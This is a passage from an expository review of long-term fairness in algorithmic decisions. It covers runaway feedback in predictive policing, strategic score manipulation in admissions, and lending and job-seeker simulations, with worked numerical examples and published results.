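| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 51.2% |
| 2 | 488 | 512 | 48.8 | 56.3 | 52.0% |
| 3 | 480 | 520 | 48.0 | 57.2 | 52.6% |
| 4 | 474 | 526 | 47.4 | 57.9 | 53.1% |

District B has 11/21 of the crime, or 52.4%. Its share of patrols passes that figure in the fourth month and keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share tends to 100%, however small the difference between the two rates.

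If the rates are exactly equal, the urn settles on a random split that depends on the balls it started with and, on average, matches the initial split. A city whose records start at 80 to 20, perhaps because of where officers used to patrol, can therefore expect its patrols to stay at about 80 to 20, even though the districts have the same amount of crime. This may be the more worrying result for fairness, because it can arise without any difference between the districts.

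### What the proof adds, and how long the runaway takes

Lum and Isaac's simulation used one city, one algorithm and one assumed rate of extra discoveries, so it is hard to tell from the simulation alone whether the growing gap came from Oakland's lopsided records, PredPol's formula or the 20% rate. The urn proof assumes that patrols are allocated in proportion to recorded crime and that the record contains only what patrols find, but it doesn't depend on any of those three factors.

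But the proof shows only where the process ends, not how long it takes. In the example above, B's share of patrols takes more than eight years to reach 60% and about 14,000 years to reach 75%, because old records accumulate and each new month changes the total less. If commanders instead look only at the previous month's incidents, the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A grows by 10% a month on average, and B gets 76% of patrols after one year and 91% after two. With only about 50 incidents a month in each district, however, chance can easily outweigh the difference between them, so a force that relies on a single month's incidents could also end up concentrating on A.

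Ensign and colleagues simulated forgetting by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per round. The proof did not cover this version, and they knew of no theorem that did. Using the Oakland data, they compared the district with the most recorded incidents (609) first with the runner-up (379) and then with a randomly chosen district (7). Based on estimated drug use, the three districts had 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the top district should have received 56.7% of patrols in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 days, its share in the urn model moved towards 100% in both.

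Ensign and colleagues ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol's algorithm, training it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Its forecasts varied wildly between runs and didn't settle at the correct shares. The algorithm therefore failed to learn the crime rates, but it didn't move steadily toward 100% as the urn does in the proof.

### Correcting for where the police looked

One remedy is to cancel the extra factors in the urn formula. When officers find an incident, the police keep the record with a probability equal to the *other* district's share of patrols. Suppose 90% of 1,000 patrols go to A and 10% to B, and both districts have a crime rate of 10%. Officers find 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The police keep 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine from each, so the record grows equally in both districts, matching their equal crime rates.

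In this example, the method discards 82 of 100 incidents. Ensign and colleagues note that one could instead keep every incident and give it less weight the more heavily the police patrol its district. Survey statisticians make a similar adjustment when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. In the simulations, discarding incidents brought the urn to roughly the right shares, and PredPol's forecasts then fluctuated around them. The method changes only the data that go into the software, so a police department could use it without access to the vendor's code.

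The correction assumes that a patrol is equally good at finding crime in both districts. If officers search people more readily in A, they will find more crime there per patrol, and the correction will treat the excess as a real difference in crime. *FairSense* also suggests that discovery rates matter, in its case those outside the hot spots.

### Crimes that residents report

Victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police on the scene about 6%, according to figures cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Residents can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their reports weaken the feedback loop between patrols and recorded crime.

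Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for the long-run split when the record contains both kinds of incident. It can be applied to Oakland's two busiest districts, where the correct share for the busier one is 56.7%:

| Weight of incidents that police discover | Long-run share of patrols for the busier district |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 6% | 56.9% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports from residents can't entirely remove the distortion, but at realistic weights they leave very little of it. The runaway loop is therefore mainly a danger for offences that police find by looking for them, such as drug possession. It should matter much less for burglary, which victims usually report.

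These figures assume that residents report the same share of crimes everywhere. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but residents report 40% of it in A and 60% in B. If police allocate patrols in proportion to reports, B will get 60% of the patrols indefinitely. The disparity doesn't grow, but it also isn't corrected, because the correction above applies only to crimes that police discover. In Lum and Isaac's simulation, poor districts got too much policing, whereas here the people who don't call the police get too little protection. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova study this problem in *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems* (2021).

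There is good evidence that reporting is unequal. Isaac cites an analysis of US victim surveys from 1973 to 2005, which found that police learned of only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. Non-white and male victims were much less likely to report violence or theft to the police. Police also decide what to record. In one study of Kensington, they were more likely to accept complaints from middle-class residents and tended to reject those from the white working class, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

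Reporting can also respond to policing. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which having 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.54% higher reporting rate for household larceny. Another study estimated that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. So reports are probably part of the feedback loop too, and more policing could raise or lower them. Lum and Isaac write that police records "do not measure crime". The records reflect a mixture of crime, police strategy and how residents get on with the police.

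Using recorded crime as the truth is a problem for simulations. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) treats Baltimore's records as if they contained every crime, then hides some of them using the same reporting probability for every neighbourhood. The paper lists both assumptions as limitations and notes that different reporting rates would change the results. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's records with those of similar areas to find unusual reporting patterns, but it cautions that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records.

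Another approach is to study only crimes whose reporting depends little on the police, as *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) did in a field experiment in Pittsburgh. It also cites a test of whether algorithmic patrols lead to discriminatory arrests, which found no significant difference in arrest rates across racial and ethnic groups between treatment and control areas. Mohler, who helped develop PredPol's algorithm, and co-authors ran a test of this kind on arrest data from Los Angeles. Such a result is evidence against the fear that the software makes arrests more discriminatory, but it can't rule out that treatment and control patrols both go too often to the same neighbourhoods.

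### What counts as a fair share of attention

Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime. Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, start from equality of opportunity instead. In their version, someone who commits a crime should run the same risk of arrest in every district. They call the average share of a district's incidents that the agency finds its discovery probability, and they call an allocation α-fair if

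|f_i − f_j| ≤ α for every pair of districts i and j

where f is the discovery probability. Setting α to 0 demands exact equality, and setting it to 1 demands nothing.

The patrol allocation that equalizes discovery probabilities depends on how officers find crime. If they stop people at random, patrols must be proportional to population, whatever the crime rates. At the other extreme, which Elzayn and colleagues call the precision model, each officer finds one incident as long as there are any left to find. The allocation then depends on how crime varies from day to day as well as on its average. Suppose district A has four incidents every day, district B alternates between two and six, and each has four officers. Both average four incidents a day, so patrols are proportional to crime. Officers find every incident in A, but in B they find 100% on quiet days and 67% on busy ones. The discovery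 probability is therefore 100% in A and 83% on average in B, a gap of 17 points.

The agency also has to learn how much crime there is. If it sends four officers to a district and they find two incidents, it knows there were two, but if they find four, there may have been more. Elzayn and colleagues prove that without assumptions about how incident counts vary, any method guaranteed to arrive at a fair allocation must send vast numbers of officers to each district in turn, which no police force would do.

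The agency can overcome this difficulty by assuming that daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events. It can then estimate each district's average while allowing for the days when its officers ran out. It deploys officers using the best fair allocation for its current estimates, updates the estimates and repeats. Elzayn and colleagues prove that this process converges to the best fair allocation, without runaway feedback. The urn model fails because it treats a count of four the same way regardless of how many officers were looking. In Philadelphia's records from 2006 to 2016, counts were close to Poisson and the method converged quickly, although the test again used crimes reported to the police as the ground truth.

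### When incidents respond to attention

In all of these models the crime rate stays the same whatever the police do. D'Amour and colleagues added the allocation problem and its fairness constraint to Google's toolkit, where incident rates can also change in response to attention. The decision-maker has to discover incidents at several sites. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes the decision-maker as never having enough attention to cover them all. Each unit of attention catches or prevents one incident. The measure of unfairness is the largest gap in discovery probability between any two sites.

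An invented example shows how a fair allocation can become unfair when incident rates respond to inspections. Site A has eight incidents, site B has four, and the agency has six inspectors. Sending four to A and two to B gives both sites a discovery probability of 50%. If the rates were fixed, this allocation would be fair in every round. Now suppose that each site gains 1.5 incidents per round and loses half an incident for every inspector it received. After one round A has 7.5 incidents and B has 4.5, so the same allocation gives discovery probabilities of 53% in A and 44% in B. After another round the figures are 57% and 40%, a gap of 17 points. To stay fair, the agency has to keep moving inspectors to B until each site has three.

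Runaway feedback can also stop if crime rates respond to patrols. In the two-district example, suppose the crime rates are still 10% in A and 11% in B when each district gets 500 patrols a month, and every additional 100 patrols lower a district's rate by half a percentage point. As patrols shift towards B, its crime rate falls and A's rises. At 600 patrols in B and 400 in A, both rates are 10.5%, and the shift ends. But because B has 50% more patrols, officers record 63 incidents a month there and 42 in A, so someone who saw only the records would conclude that B was more dangerous.

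Later researchers used the environment to train policies by trial and error. Yu and colleagues report that their trained policies found more incidents than hand-designed rules did and violated the fairness requirement less. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured short-term and long-term fairness separately, and based the long-term measure on how incidents were distributed across the sites. The method with the best short-term fairness was among the worst on long-term fairness and overall performance. These comparisons hold for one artificial world, and the toolkit's *Environments* page describes its scenarios as "stylized toy examples" in which good performance certifies nothing about the real world.

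*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) estimates the current gap from a system's past decisions instead of predicting it. The method subtracts the accumulated effect of earlier decisions from each observation, averages the results to estimate where the population started, and then adds the effects back to estimate where it is now. The estimate has a proven margin of error and requires no assumptions about how the agency chooses its actions. But the method requires knowing how much each action shifts the expected number of incidents. For a police force, this includes how much crime a patrol deters, which is hard to learn from crime records because they also rise when more officers are there to write them.

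## Applicants who change their scores or stop applying

In Google's lending simulation, the environment selects who applies, and only loans change people's scores. Real applicants often have some idea of what a bank or college looks for. Some spend money and effort to look better on paper, and others give up applying. Both reactions change the data that the decision-maker learns from, and both tend to go worse for people who start with less.

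### Paying for a higher score

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) defines strategic manipulation as changing observable features without changing true qualifications. For example, a student may cheat on a test, or a loan applicant may open several new accounts to raise a credit score. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) uses the example of preparation for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Preparation courses teach some content, but they also train students in the exam's format, and access to them differs by income and race.

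In their model, a college publishes its admission rule and applicants then respond to it. Admission is worth 1 to every applicant. Someone with a true score of x who presents a score of y therefore ends up with

f(y) − (c(y) − c(x))

where f(y) is 1 if the college admits people with a score of y and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the cost function of the applicant's group. Nobody pays more than 1, and nobody pays for points that don't turn a rejection into an admission. Any given improvement costs members of group B at least as much as members of group A. "Cost" covers more than fees, since the same fee is a bigger sacrifice for a poor family.

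The college wants to admit everyone whose true score is at least τ, but it sees only the scores that people present. If all applicants came from one group, it could set its threshold at

σ = c⁻¹(c(τ) + 1)

which is the highest score that a barely qualified applicant would pay to reach. All qualified applicants would get in and nobody else would, so manipulation would waste money but cause no wrong decisions. Two groups with different costs have two such thresholds. Hu and colleagues assume that the college has to use a single one, because institutions can rarely apply separate rules to legally protected groups.

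In the invented example below, each group has 100 applicants with true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with 60 or more are qualified. Raising a score by one point costs 1/20 of the value of admission in group A and 1/10 in group B, so members of A will raise their scores by up to 20 points and members of B by up to 10. If each group had its own threshold, 80 for A and 70 for B would admit exactly the qualified applicants. "Net benefit" is the number of people admitted minus the group's total cost of raising scores, with each admission valued at 1.

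| Situation | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | College's mistakes | Net benefit to A | Net benefit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can raise a score; threshold 60 | 40 | 40 | none | 40 | 40 |
| Threshold 60 | 60 | 50 | admits 30 unqualified people (20 A, 10 B) | 50 | 45 |
| Threshold 70 | 50 | 40 | admits 10 unqualified people (all A) | 40 | 35 |
| Threshold 80 | 40 | 30 | rejects 10 qualified people (all B) | 30 | 25 |
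| Threshold 75, with a subsidy for B | 45 | 40 | admits 5 unqualified people (all A) | 35 | 32.5 |

At a threshold of 70, every mistake benefits someone in group A, and at 80 every mistake hurts someone in group B. In between, the college makes both kinds of mistake. Hu and colleagues prove that a college trying to minimise its losses from mistakes always picks a threshold in this range, so its mistakes can only favour A or hurt B. With linear costs, the same holds when the college looks at several features instead of one score. The two groups in the table are equally qualified, so the whole disparity comes from the difference in what they pay to raise a score by one point.

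Without a subsidy, the college makes 10 mistakes at any threshold between 70 and 80, so if it only counts mistakes, it has no reason to prefer one threshold to another. This tie depends on every point costing the same. If each further point costs more than the last, Hu and colleagues show that a college facing evenly spread groups like these will choose the top of the range, where group B suffers all the mistakes. This is probably more realistic for exams, since the last few points are usually the hardest to gain.

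Hu and colleagues prove that subsidizing group B's test preparation can make both groups worse off and benefit only the institution that pays the subsidy. In the last row of the table, the college pays a third of group B's costs. It thinks rejecting a qualified person is worse than admitting an unqualified one, so without the subsidy it would use a threshold of 70. With the subsidy, members of B can afford to raise their scores by 15 points instead of 10, and the college raises its threshold to 75, which halves its mistakes. Group B gets no additional places, and its qualified members with true scores below 75 mostly spend more than before. Group A loses places. In this example, the college and both groups would do better if nobody could raise a score at all.

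If the college had set its threshold at 80, the same subsidy would have let in five more qualified people from group B without making group A worse off, so this is not an argument against subsidies in general.

### What qualified people have to spend

A college that counts only its admission errors ignores what its rule costs qualified people. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the minimum cost of getting admitted, averaged over all qualified people, whether or not they choose to incur it. In the example above, the burden at a threshold of 70 is 0.0625 for group A and 0.125 for group B. Raising the threshold to 80 quadruples both burdens, to 0.25 and 0.5, and also quadruples the gap between them.

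If group B's costs are κ times group A's, and the qualified members of both groups have the same true scores, then

gap in burden = (κ − 1) × burden on group A

so anything that makes the threshold costlier for group A to reach also widens the gap. In the example κ is 2, and the gap equals A's burden.

Milli and colleagues also prove that when people manipulate their scores, an institution can improve on the accuracy of its naive threshold, the one that would be best if nobody manipulated, only by setting a stricter one, which increases the burden. The college in the table makes 30 mistakes at its naive threshold of 60, where the burden is zero, and 10 mistakes at 70. They recommend weighing accuracy against burden and often choosing a threshold between the naive one and the most accurate one. In one of their examples, standardised tests can cost applicants hundreds of dollars, and a university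 stops requiring them because the scores improve its decisions very little.

A gap in burden can arise even if raising a score by one point costs everyone the same, because qualified members of one group may start with lower scores. In the same 301,536 credit scores that the delayed-impact study used, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A higher lending threshold widened the gap in burden at every cost per point they tried. The data include the scores but not the cost of raising them, so the direction of this effect is better supported than its size.

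These models treat all spending on scores as waste. If a preparation course also teaches mathematics, some of what the table counts as cost is an investment, and a stricter threshold might produce more qualified people. The models also assume the college can admit everyone above its threshold. At a selective college with a fixed number of places, one applicant's extra points can push another out. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) models this competition by making the reward depend on an applicant's rank after everyone has made an effort.

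### Retraining on the scores people present

College admissions was one of the three problems that D'Amour and colleagues simulated with Google's toolkit. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) uses the same scenario. In its version, a college tries to admit the applicants who will succeed. Applicants can pay to raise their test scores, but those in the disadvantaged group can less easily afford it. Whether a student succeeds depends only on the original score.

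The paper also borrows its measures of fairness from D'Amour and colleagues. It measures the social burden on each group, how many people the college admits from each group over the whole run, and what share the college admits of all the applicants who would have succeeded. Measuring over the whole run matters because a simulated college can keep retraining on the students it gets, whereas the colleges in the theoretical models know everyone's costs and find the best threshold in one step.

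The invented college from the table illustrates what retraining does. Suppose it knows nothing about manipulation and starts with a threshold of 60. Everyone who needs more points buys just enough to reach the threshold, so 30 people apply with a score of exactly 60, and all of them are unqualified. Each year, if most of the students who scored exactly at the threshold fail, the college raises it by one point. It stops at 68, where 14 of the 30 students at the threshold fail, down from 16 at 67.

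After eight years of retraining, the social burden has risen from zero to 0.04 for group A and 0.08 for group B, though the college never looked at anyone's group. It still admits 14 unqualified people, 12 of them from A. If the college had understood how applicants respond, it would have raised its threshold further, to 70, and made only 10 mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that if an institution takes people's current scores as given, the thresholds it has no reason to change form a range, with the most accurate threshold at the top. They see this as an advantage, because the lower thresholds in the range place a smaller burden on qualified people.

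The invented college in this example learns which students failed. If it instead recorded every admitted student as qualified, it would have no failures to learn from and would stay at 60. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) considers a college that retrains its model every year, partly on labels the model itself assigned. In the paper's illustration, applicants respond to each new rule, and over 14 rounds the college's dividing line between qualified and unqualified students moves away from the true one.

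Retraining can also discourage real effort. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft Research, a school admits students with scores of at least 1400. If one group's scores fall below that level, its students have less reason to study than students in the other group. A year later there are fewer qualified people with scores between 1200 and 1500, so the school raises its threshold to 1500. The group's incentive to study falls again, and some of its students in effect stop competing, although none of them has manipulated anything.

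### When the people a model serves badly leave

A group can also shrink because a model works badly for it. Palit and colleagues trace this idea, known as representation disparity, to *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) by Hashimoto and co-authors. A model that minimises its average error fits the largest group best. If people leave when the model works badly for them, the smaller group loses more of its members and contributes less to the next round of training data, so the next model fits it even worse.

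Suppose a service has 600 users from group 1 and 400 from group 2. Its accuracy for each group is 50% plus half that group's share of users, and every user it classifies incorrectly leaves.

| Round | Users in group 1 | Users in group 2 | Group 2's share | Accuracy for group 1 | Accuracy for group 2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 40% | 80% | 70% | 76% |
| 1 | 480 | 280 | 37% | 82% | 68% | 77% |
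| 2 | 392 | 192 | 33% | 84% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 327 | 127 | 28% | 86% | 64% | 80% |

Average accuracy improves in every round, although the service has lost more than half of its users and is getting worse for group 2. An operator who watched only the average would think retraining was working.

The example meets the condition in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 theorem, since a group with a larger share gets better treatment, and better treatment keeps more of its members. Their warning about fairness criteria also applies. If the operator equalised something other than errors, such as the price each group pays, people would still leave because of the errors.

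### Eutopia: wealth that brings in more applications

The lending simulator Eutopia, which Palit and colleagues released in July 2026, lets decisions affect both how rich people are and how often they apply. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth derived from a standard set of income records. Men are on average about 13 thousand dollars richer at the start. When the bank lends to someone who repays,

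new wealth = old wealth + 0.17 × size of the loan

and in all other cases wealth stays the same. Loans average about 30 thousand dollars, so a typical repaid loan makes the borrower about 5 thousand richer. A default costs the bank the whole loan but costs the borrower nothing. Overlending, the main danger in the delayed-impact model, therefore can't hurt borrowers in Eutopia. More loans always mean more wealth on average, and the only question is who gets them.

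The bank earns 18% interest, so it breaks even on an applicant whose default risk is 0.18/1.18, or 15.3%. Among both men and women, the risk ranges from 25% for those who were poorest at the start to 5% for the richest, and averages 15%, so lending to everybody is barely profitable.

How often a group applies depends mostly on its relative wealth. Compared with a normal rate of 1, its basic rate is

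1 + 2 × (group's average wealth / population's average wealth − 1)

but never less than a quarter. If men are 10% richer than the average person and women 10% poorer, men apply at 1.2 times the normal rate and women at 0.8 times, or three applications to every two. Each approval also temporarily raises the group's rate, by enough to produce roughly 0.15 further applications. Rejections have no direct effect. When women stop applying in Eutopia, they do so mainly because they have fallen behind in wealth, and much less because rejections have put them off.

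The formula has a large effect even when the bank treats everyone identically. When Palit and colleagues simulated a bank that approves every application, the gap in average wealth grew from $13,000 to $3,263,000, and men's wealth grew about ten times as fast as women's. By the end, the formula puts women at the minimum rate, a quarter of the normal rate, and men at about 2.6 times the normal rate. Most of the tenfold difference comes from that minimum. By the same calculation, a minimum of half the normal rate would have led to a ratio of between four and five.

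### Two learners and six objectives

Palit and colleagues compared two learning programs that played the bank. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which improves by trial and error, treated the population as fixed. A performative learner also calculated how its decisions would change people's wealth and applications. Each trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 decision steps, then ran for another 3,000 while continuing to learn. They repeated every experiment with 10 random seeds.

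The six fairness objectives concern either the groups' average wealth or their true positive rates. For each, the bank gets a reward for the sum of the two groups' figures, a reward for the lower figure, or a penalty for the gap between them. The bank also seeks profit, and a weight determines how much fairness counts relative to profit. An automatic procedure raises this weight while the bank misses its fairness target and lowers it once the bank meets the target.

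Under five of the six objectives, the ordinary learner ended up approving nearly everyone, with wealth gaps between 3,116 and 3,190. The performative learner made more profit and left a smaller wealth gap under all six. Its results are below. Wealth is in thousands of dollars, and the number after each ± is the standard deviation across the 10 runs.

| What the performative learner pursued besides profit | Final wealth gap | Growth of men's wealth relative to women's | Profit (millions) | Men / women who never got a loan |
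|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,181 ± 110 | 4.67 | 7.50 ± 0.19 | – |
| Small wealth gap, fixed weight | 46.5 ± 82.1 | 1.05 | 4.91 ± 0.58 | 1% / 1% |
| Small wealth gap, automatic weight | 71.9 ± 298.0 | 1.06 | 1.30 ± 0.97 | 0% / 0% |
| Wealth of the poorer group | 3,082 ± 27 | 0.10 | 1.27 ± 0.06 | 0% / 0% |
| Total wealth | 1,956 ± 1,013 | 0.14 | 4.72 ± 1.35 | 6% / 0% |
| Small gap in true positive rates | 1,087 ± 332 | 3.98 | 7.44 ± 0.41 | 24% / 21% |
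| Lower of the true positive rates | 208 ± 1,329 | 1.23 | 6.71 ± 1.23 | 26% / 15% |
| Sum of the true positive rates | 535 ± 1,187 | 1.78 | 6.76 ± 1.14 | 25% / 17% |

The main result is that the wealth gap ended far smaller when the penalty was on the wealth gap itself than when it was on the gap in true positive rates. With a fixed weight, the wealth-gap penalty led to a final gap of 46.5, and the bank kept about two thirds of its maximum profit. With the penalty on true positive rates, the wealth gap ended at 1,087. The spread between runs is far too small to explain that difference. The gap of 46.5 is larger than the initial gap, but by then men had gained roughly 780 thousand dollars each and women 750 thousand, so the groups were much closer in relative terms.

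The penalty on true positive rates failed because the bank could satisfy it early. After that, the weight on fairness fell almost to zero and the bank pursued profit. It approved 65% of applications from each group, but men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, so men received 318 loans each on average and women 80. By the end, fewer than 2% of women received a loan in any one episode, compared with 12% of men. A bank can't permanently satisfy a penalty on the wealth gap, because the richer group's extra applications keep reopening the gap.

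The objectives based on true positive rates also left between 15% and 26% of each group without any loan. They reward a bank only for lending to creditworthy applicants. Since a person's risk of default never changes in these experiments, someone who starts as a bad risk cannot become a better one.

Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness requires targeting outcomes instead of decisions, but in their own results, targeting wealth worked only when the bank also faced a penalty for a wealth gap in either direction. The other two wealth-based objectives left larger wealth gaps than any objective based on true positive rates, this time in women's favour. When the bank aimed to raise the wealth of the poorer group, it began by strongly favouring women, who overtook men. It then settled on approving nearly everyone, and the application formula enlarged the women's lead until they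 had received about ten times as many loans as men.

### How firm the Eutopia result is

The wealth gaps in the table compare men's and women's wealth after averaging each over all runs. If men finish 1,000 ahead in one run and women finish 1,000 ahead in another, the reported gap is zero. The objective that rewards the lower true positive rate has a reported gap of only 208, but the standard deviation is 1,329, and which group ends up richer varies from run to run. With the penalty on the wealth gap and the automatic weight, the reported gap was 72, but the average gap within a run was 252. With the fixed weight, the reported gap was 46.5 with a standard deviation of 82, which suggests that women finished ahead in some runs, so the typical gap was probably somewhat larger than reported.

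The fixed weight also gave this objective an advantage over the other five, which all used the automatic procedure. Palit and colleagues set it at 1.87, between the extremes of the automatic weights. With the automatic procedure, the same objective earned about 17% of the maximum profit instead of 65%. The amount of profit given up for a small wealth gap therefore depends heavily on one number that someone has to choose. The other objectives might also have done better with a well-chosen weight.

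It is less clear that the bank has to predict how people will respond. Palit and colleagues also tried another ordinary learner, soft actor-critic, which treats the population as fixed. With the penalty on the wealth gap, it reached an average gap of 8 and a profit of 5.26 million, both better than the performative learner's results. They did not use it as their main comparison because it learned nearly the same cutoff under most objectives and the fairness term had little effect on it. That is a reasonable objection to the learner in general, but its result on this objective is still evidence against the need for a performative one.

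The comparison between the two main learners is also uneven, because the ordinary learner trained in a world where wealth reset at the start of every episode, while the performative learner trained in one where wealth accumulated, as it did in the final test. The performative learner's calculations also started from the simulator's own wealth figures and application rates. A real bank would have to estimate how its loans affect future applications, and might get this wrong.

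Doubling the strength of the population's response to loans raised the average gap within a run from 252 to 1,201, with a standard deviation of 1,193. The gap stayed small in some runs and grew out of control in others. These tests used the automatic weight, so they don't show how well the fixed-weight version would have performed.

### Fairness that improves because people leave

When people stop applying, a bank can appear to become fairer without treating anyone better. Suppose each of two groups has 100 good borrowers. The bank accepts 50 from group 1 and 80 from group 2, so their true positive rates differ by 30 percentage points. Of the good borrowers it rejects, 40 from group 1 and 5 from group 2 never apply again. Next year the bank accepts the same people as before. Its true positive rate is now 50/60, or 83%, for group 1 and 80/95, or 84%, for group 2. The gap has shrunk to about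 1 point because most of the good borrowers rejected from group 1 no longer apply.

This is survivorship bias, which means judging a process only by the people who remain in it. Counting the people who left would give the original rates of 50% and 80%. A simulator can count them, but a real bank has no record of who decided not to apply. The bank therefore has less information than it does under selective labels, where it still has each rejected applicant's file.

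Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulated applicants who stop applying over five rounds of lending. Each applicant can see the bank's decisions about 10 neighbours in a social network, 8 from the same group and 2 from the other. Applicants who would default leave after one rejection. Applicants who would repay leave after two rejections in a row, or after one if the bank is rejecting a larger share of their same-group neighbours than of their other neighbours.

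The bank either followed no fairness rule or applied one of the two static criteria or a causal rule. The causal rule requires that a person would have the same chance of approval at a chosen future step if they had belonged to the other group. Long-term unfairness in the table is how far the groups' outcomes have diverged through accumulated changes in their features. A value of zero is perfectly fair.

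| Bank's rule | Still applying at step 5 | Gap between groups in share still applying, step 2 | The same gap, step 5 | Long-term unfairness, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 15.0% | 26.6 points | 14.0 points | 0.244 |
| Equality of opportunity | 22.4% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points | 0.329 |
| Demographic parity | 18.0% | 9.4 points | 2.8 points | 0.610 |
| Causal rule | 24.2% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | 0.053 |

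Part of the apparent fairness of the bank with no fairness rule came from people leaving. In the last column, this bank looks fairer than the banks that followed either static criterion, but it had also driven away far more of the disadvantaged group. If the groups started out equal in size, only about 8% of the disadvantaged group was still applying at the end, compared with 22% of the other group. When Dankloff and colleagues kept everyone in the population, the bank's measured unfairness was higher.

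Both static criteria made departures more even. Equality of opportunity narrowed the gap between the groups' departure rates without closing it. Its measured unfairness was also lower when people could leave than when everyone stayed. Demographic parity reversed the gap, so the advantaged group left faster, and it had the highest long-term unfairness of all. A bank would have needed to track both unfairness and how many people stayed from each group to detect both problems.

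The causal rule did best on every measure in the table, but the simulation's design favors it. In each round, the features of the advantaged group improve by 1.0 and those of the disadvantaged group by only 0.2, whatever the bank does. The causal rule takes later rounds into account, so it can allow for this growing difference in a way that criteria comparing the groups one round at a time can't. The bank with no fairness rule was the most accurate, correct about 73% of the time at the last step compared with 68% to 69% for the others.

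The conditions for leaving are also crude. With only two neighbours from the other group, an applicant can only observe a rejection rate of 0%, 50% or 100% for that group. If both neighbours have left, the formula sets the rate to zero, and a rejected applicant then leaves if even one neighbour from their own group was rejected. Departures can therefore cause more departures, partly because of how the formula handles missing neighbours.

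Dankloff and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't report the spread across repeated runs, so small differences between the rules may be noise. The 26.6-point gap is harder to dismiss as noise, but whether it represents a harm depends on what happens to the people who leave. They may be switching to a competing lender, as Dankloff and colleagues acknowledge, and some might get better terms there. The simulation includes only one bank, so it doesn't model this possibility.

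## Simulations with individual job seekers and several institutions

A person rejected by one bank can try another, and a job seeker can apply to several employers. The outcome depends on the person's own record and on what the other institutions do. Researchers study such cases with agent-based simulation, in which every person and institution is an "agent" with its own history and rules for acting. (In the papers on Google's toolkit, "agent" usually means only the decision-maker.) In Dankloff and colleagues' lending simulation, for example, the applicants are agents who may give up after seeing how the bank treats their neighbours.

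### What averages miss

A simpler model would describe each group by its average and calculate how that average changes. Suppose a group contains 50 job seekers who each have a 10% chance of finding work in any month and 50 who each have a 50% chance. The simpler model would assign all 100 a 30% chance.

| Month | Still looking, if everyone has the average chance | Still looking, if each person has their own chance | Average chance of those still looking |
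|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 30% |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 24% |
| 2 | 49 | 53 | 19% |
| 3 | 34 | 43 | 16% |

The average chance of finding work falls by almost half in three months because the people with good chances find work first, even though nobody's own chance has changed. Splitting the group in two would fix this example. But if people also differ in how long they have been out of work and what help they have had, the number of subgroups grows quickly, and it is easier to follow each person.

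### Help for job seekers with poor prospects

The Austrian public employment service drew wide criticism for a model that sorts job seekers by their prospects of finding work, with gender as one input. *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2022) simulates a simplified service of this kind that labels people's prospects as high or low.

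Each simulated person has two skills, and employers hire on the average of the two. The first skill is unrelated to group, while the second is higher on average in the advantaged group. Employers can see both skills, but the employment service sees only the first, along with the person's group. A round of help raises each skill by

k × (highest reachable skill − current skill)

so people with low skills gain the most. At the standard setting, k is 0.002, and each round closes 0.2% of the distance to the maximum. People labelled high-prospect get one round and go straight back to the job market. People labelled low-prospect spend five time steps in training, during which nobody can hire them, and come out with six rounds of help, which close about 1.2% of the distance.

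Scher and colleagues compared two prediction models, both trained on how long earlier job seekers took to find work. One uses only the visible skill. The other also uses the person's group, which is informative only as a clue to the hidden skill. The researchers ran each model with four ways of distributing help, in both an unbiased job market and one biased towards the advantaged group, and averaged 10 runs of each combination.

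The group-aware model narrowed the skill gap between the groups under all four ways of distributing help, but never closed it. The skill-only model had almost no effect on the gap, except when the market was biased and only people labelled high-prospect received help. But the group-aware model also mislabelled people because of their group. In the unbiased market, roughly 10–20% of the people it labelled low-prospect had high prospects and would have been labelled high-prospect if they had belonged to the other group. The share was about twice as high in the biased market. Two people with identical skills could therefore be treated differently because of their group, which could not happen under the skill-only model because it ignores group.

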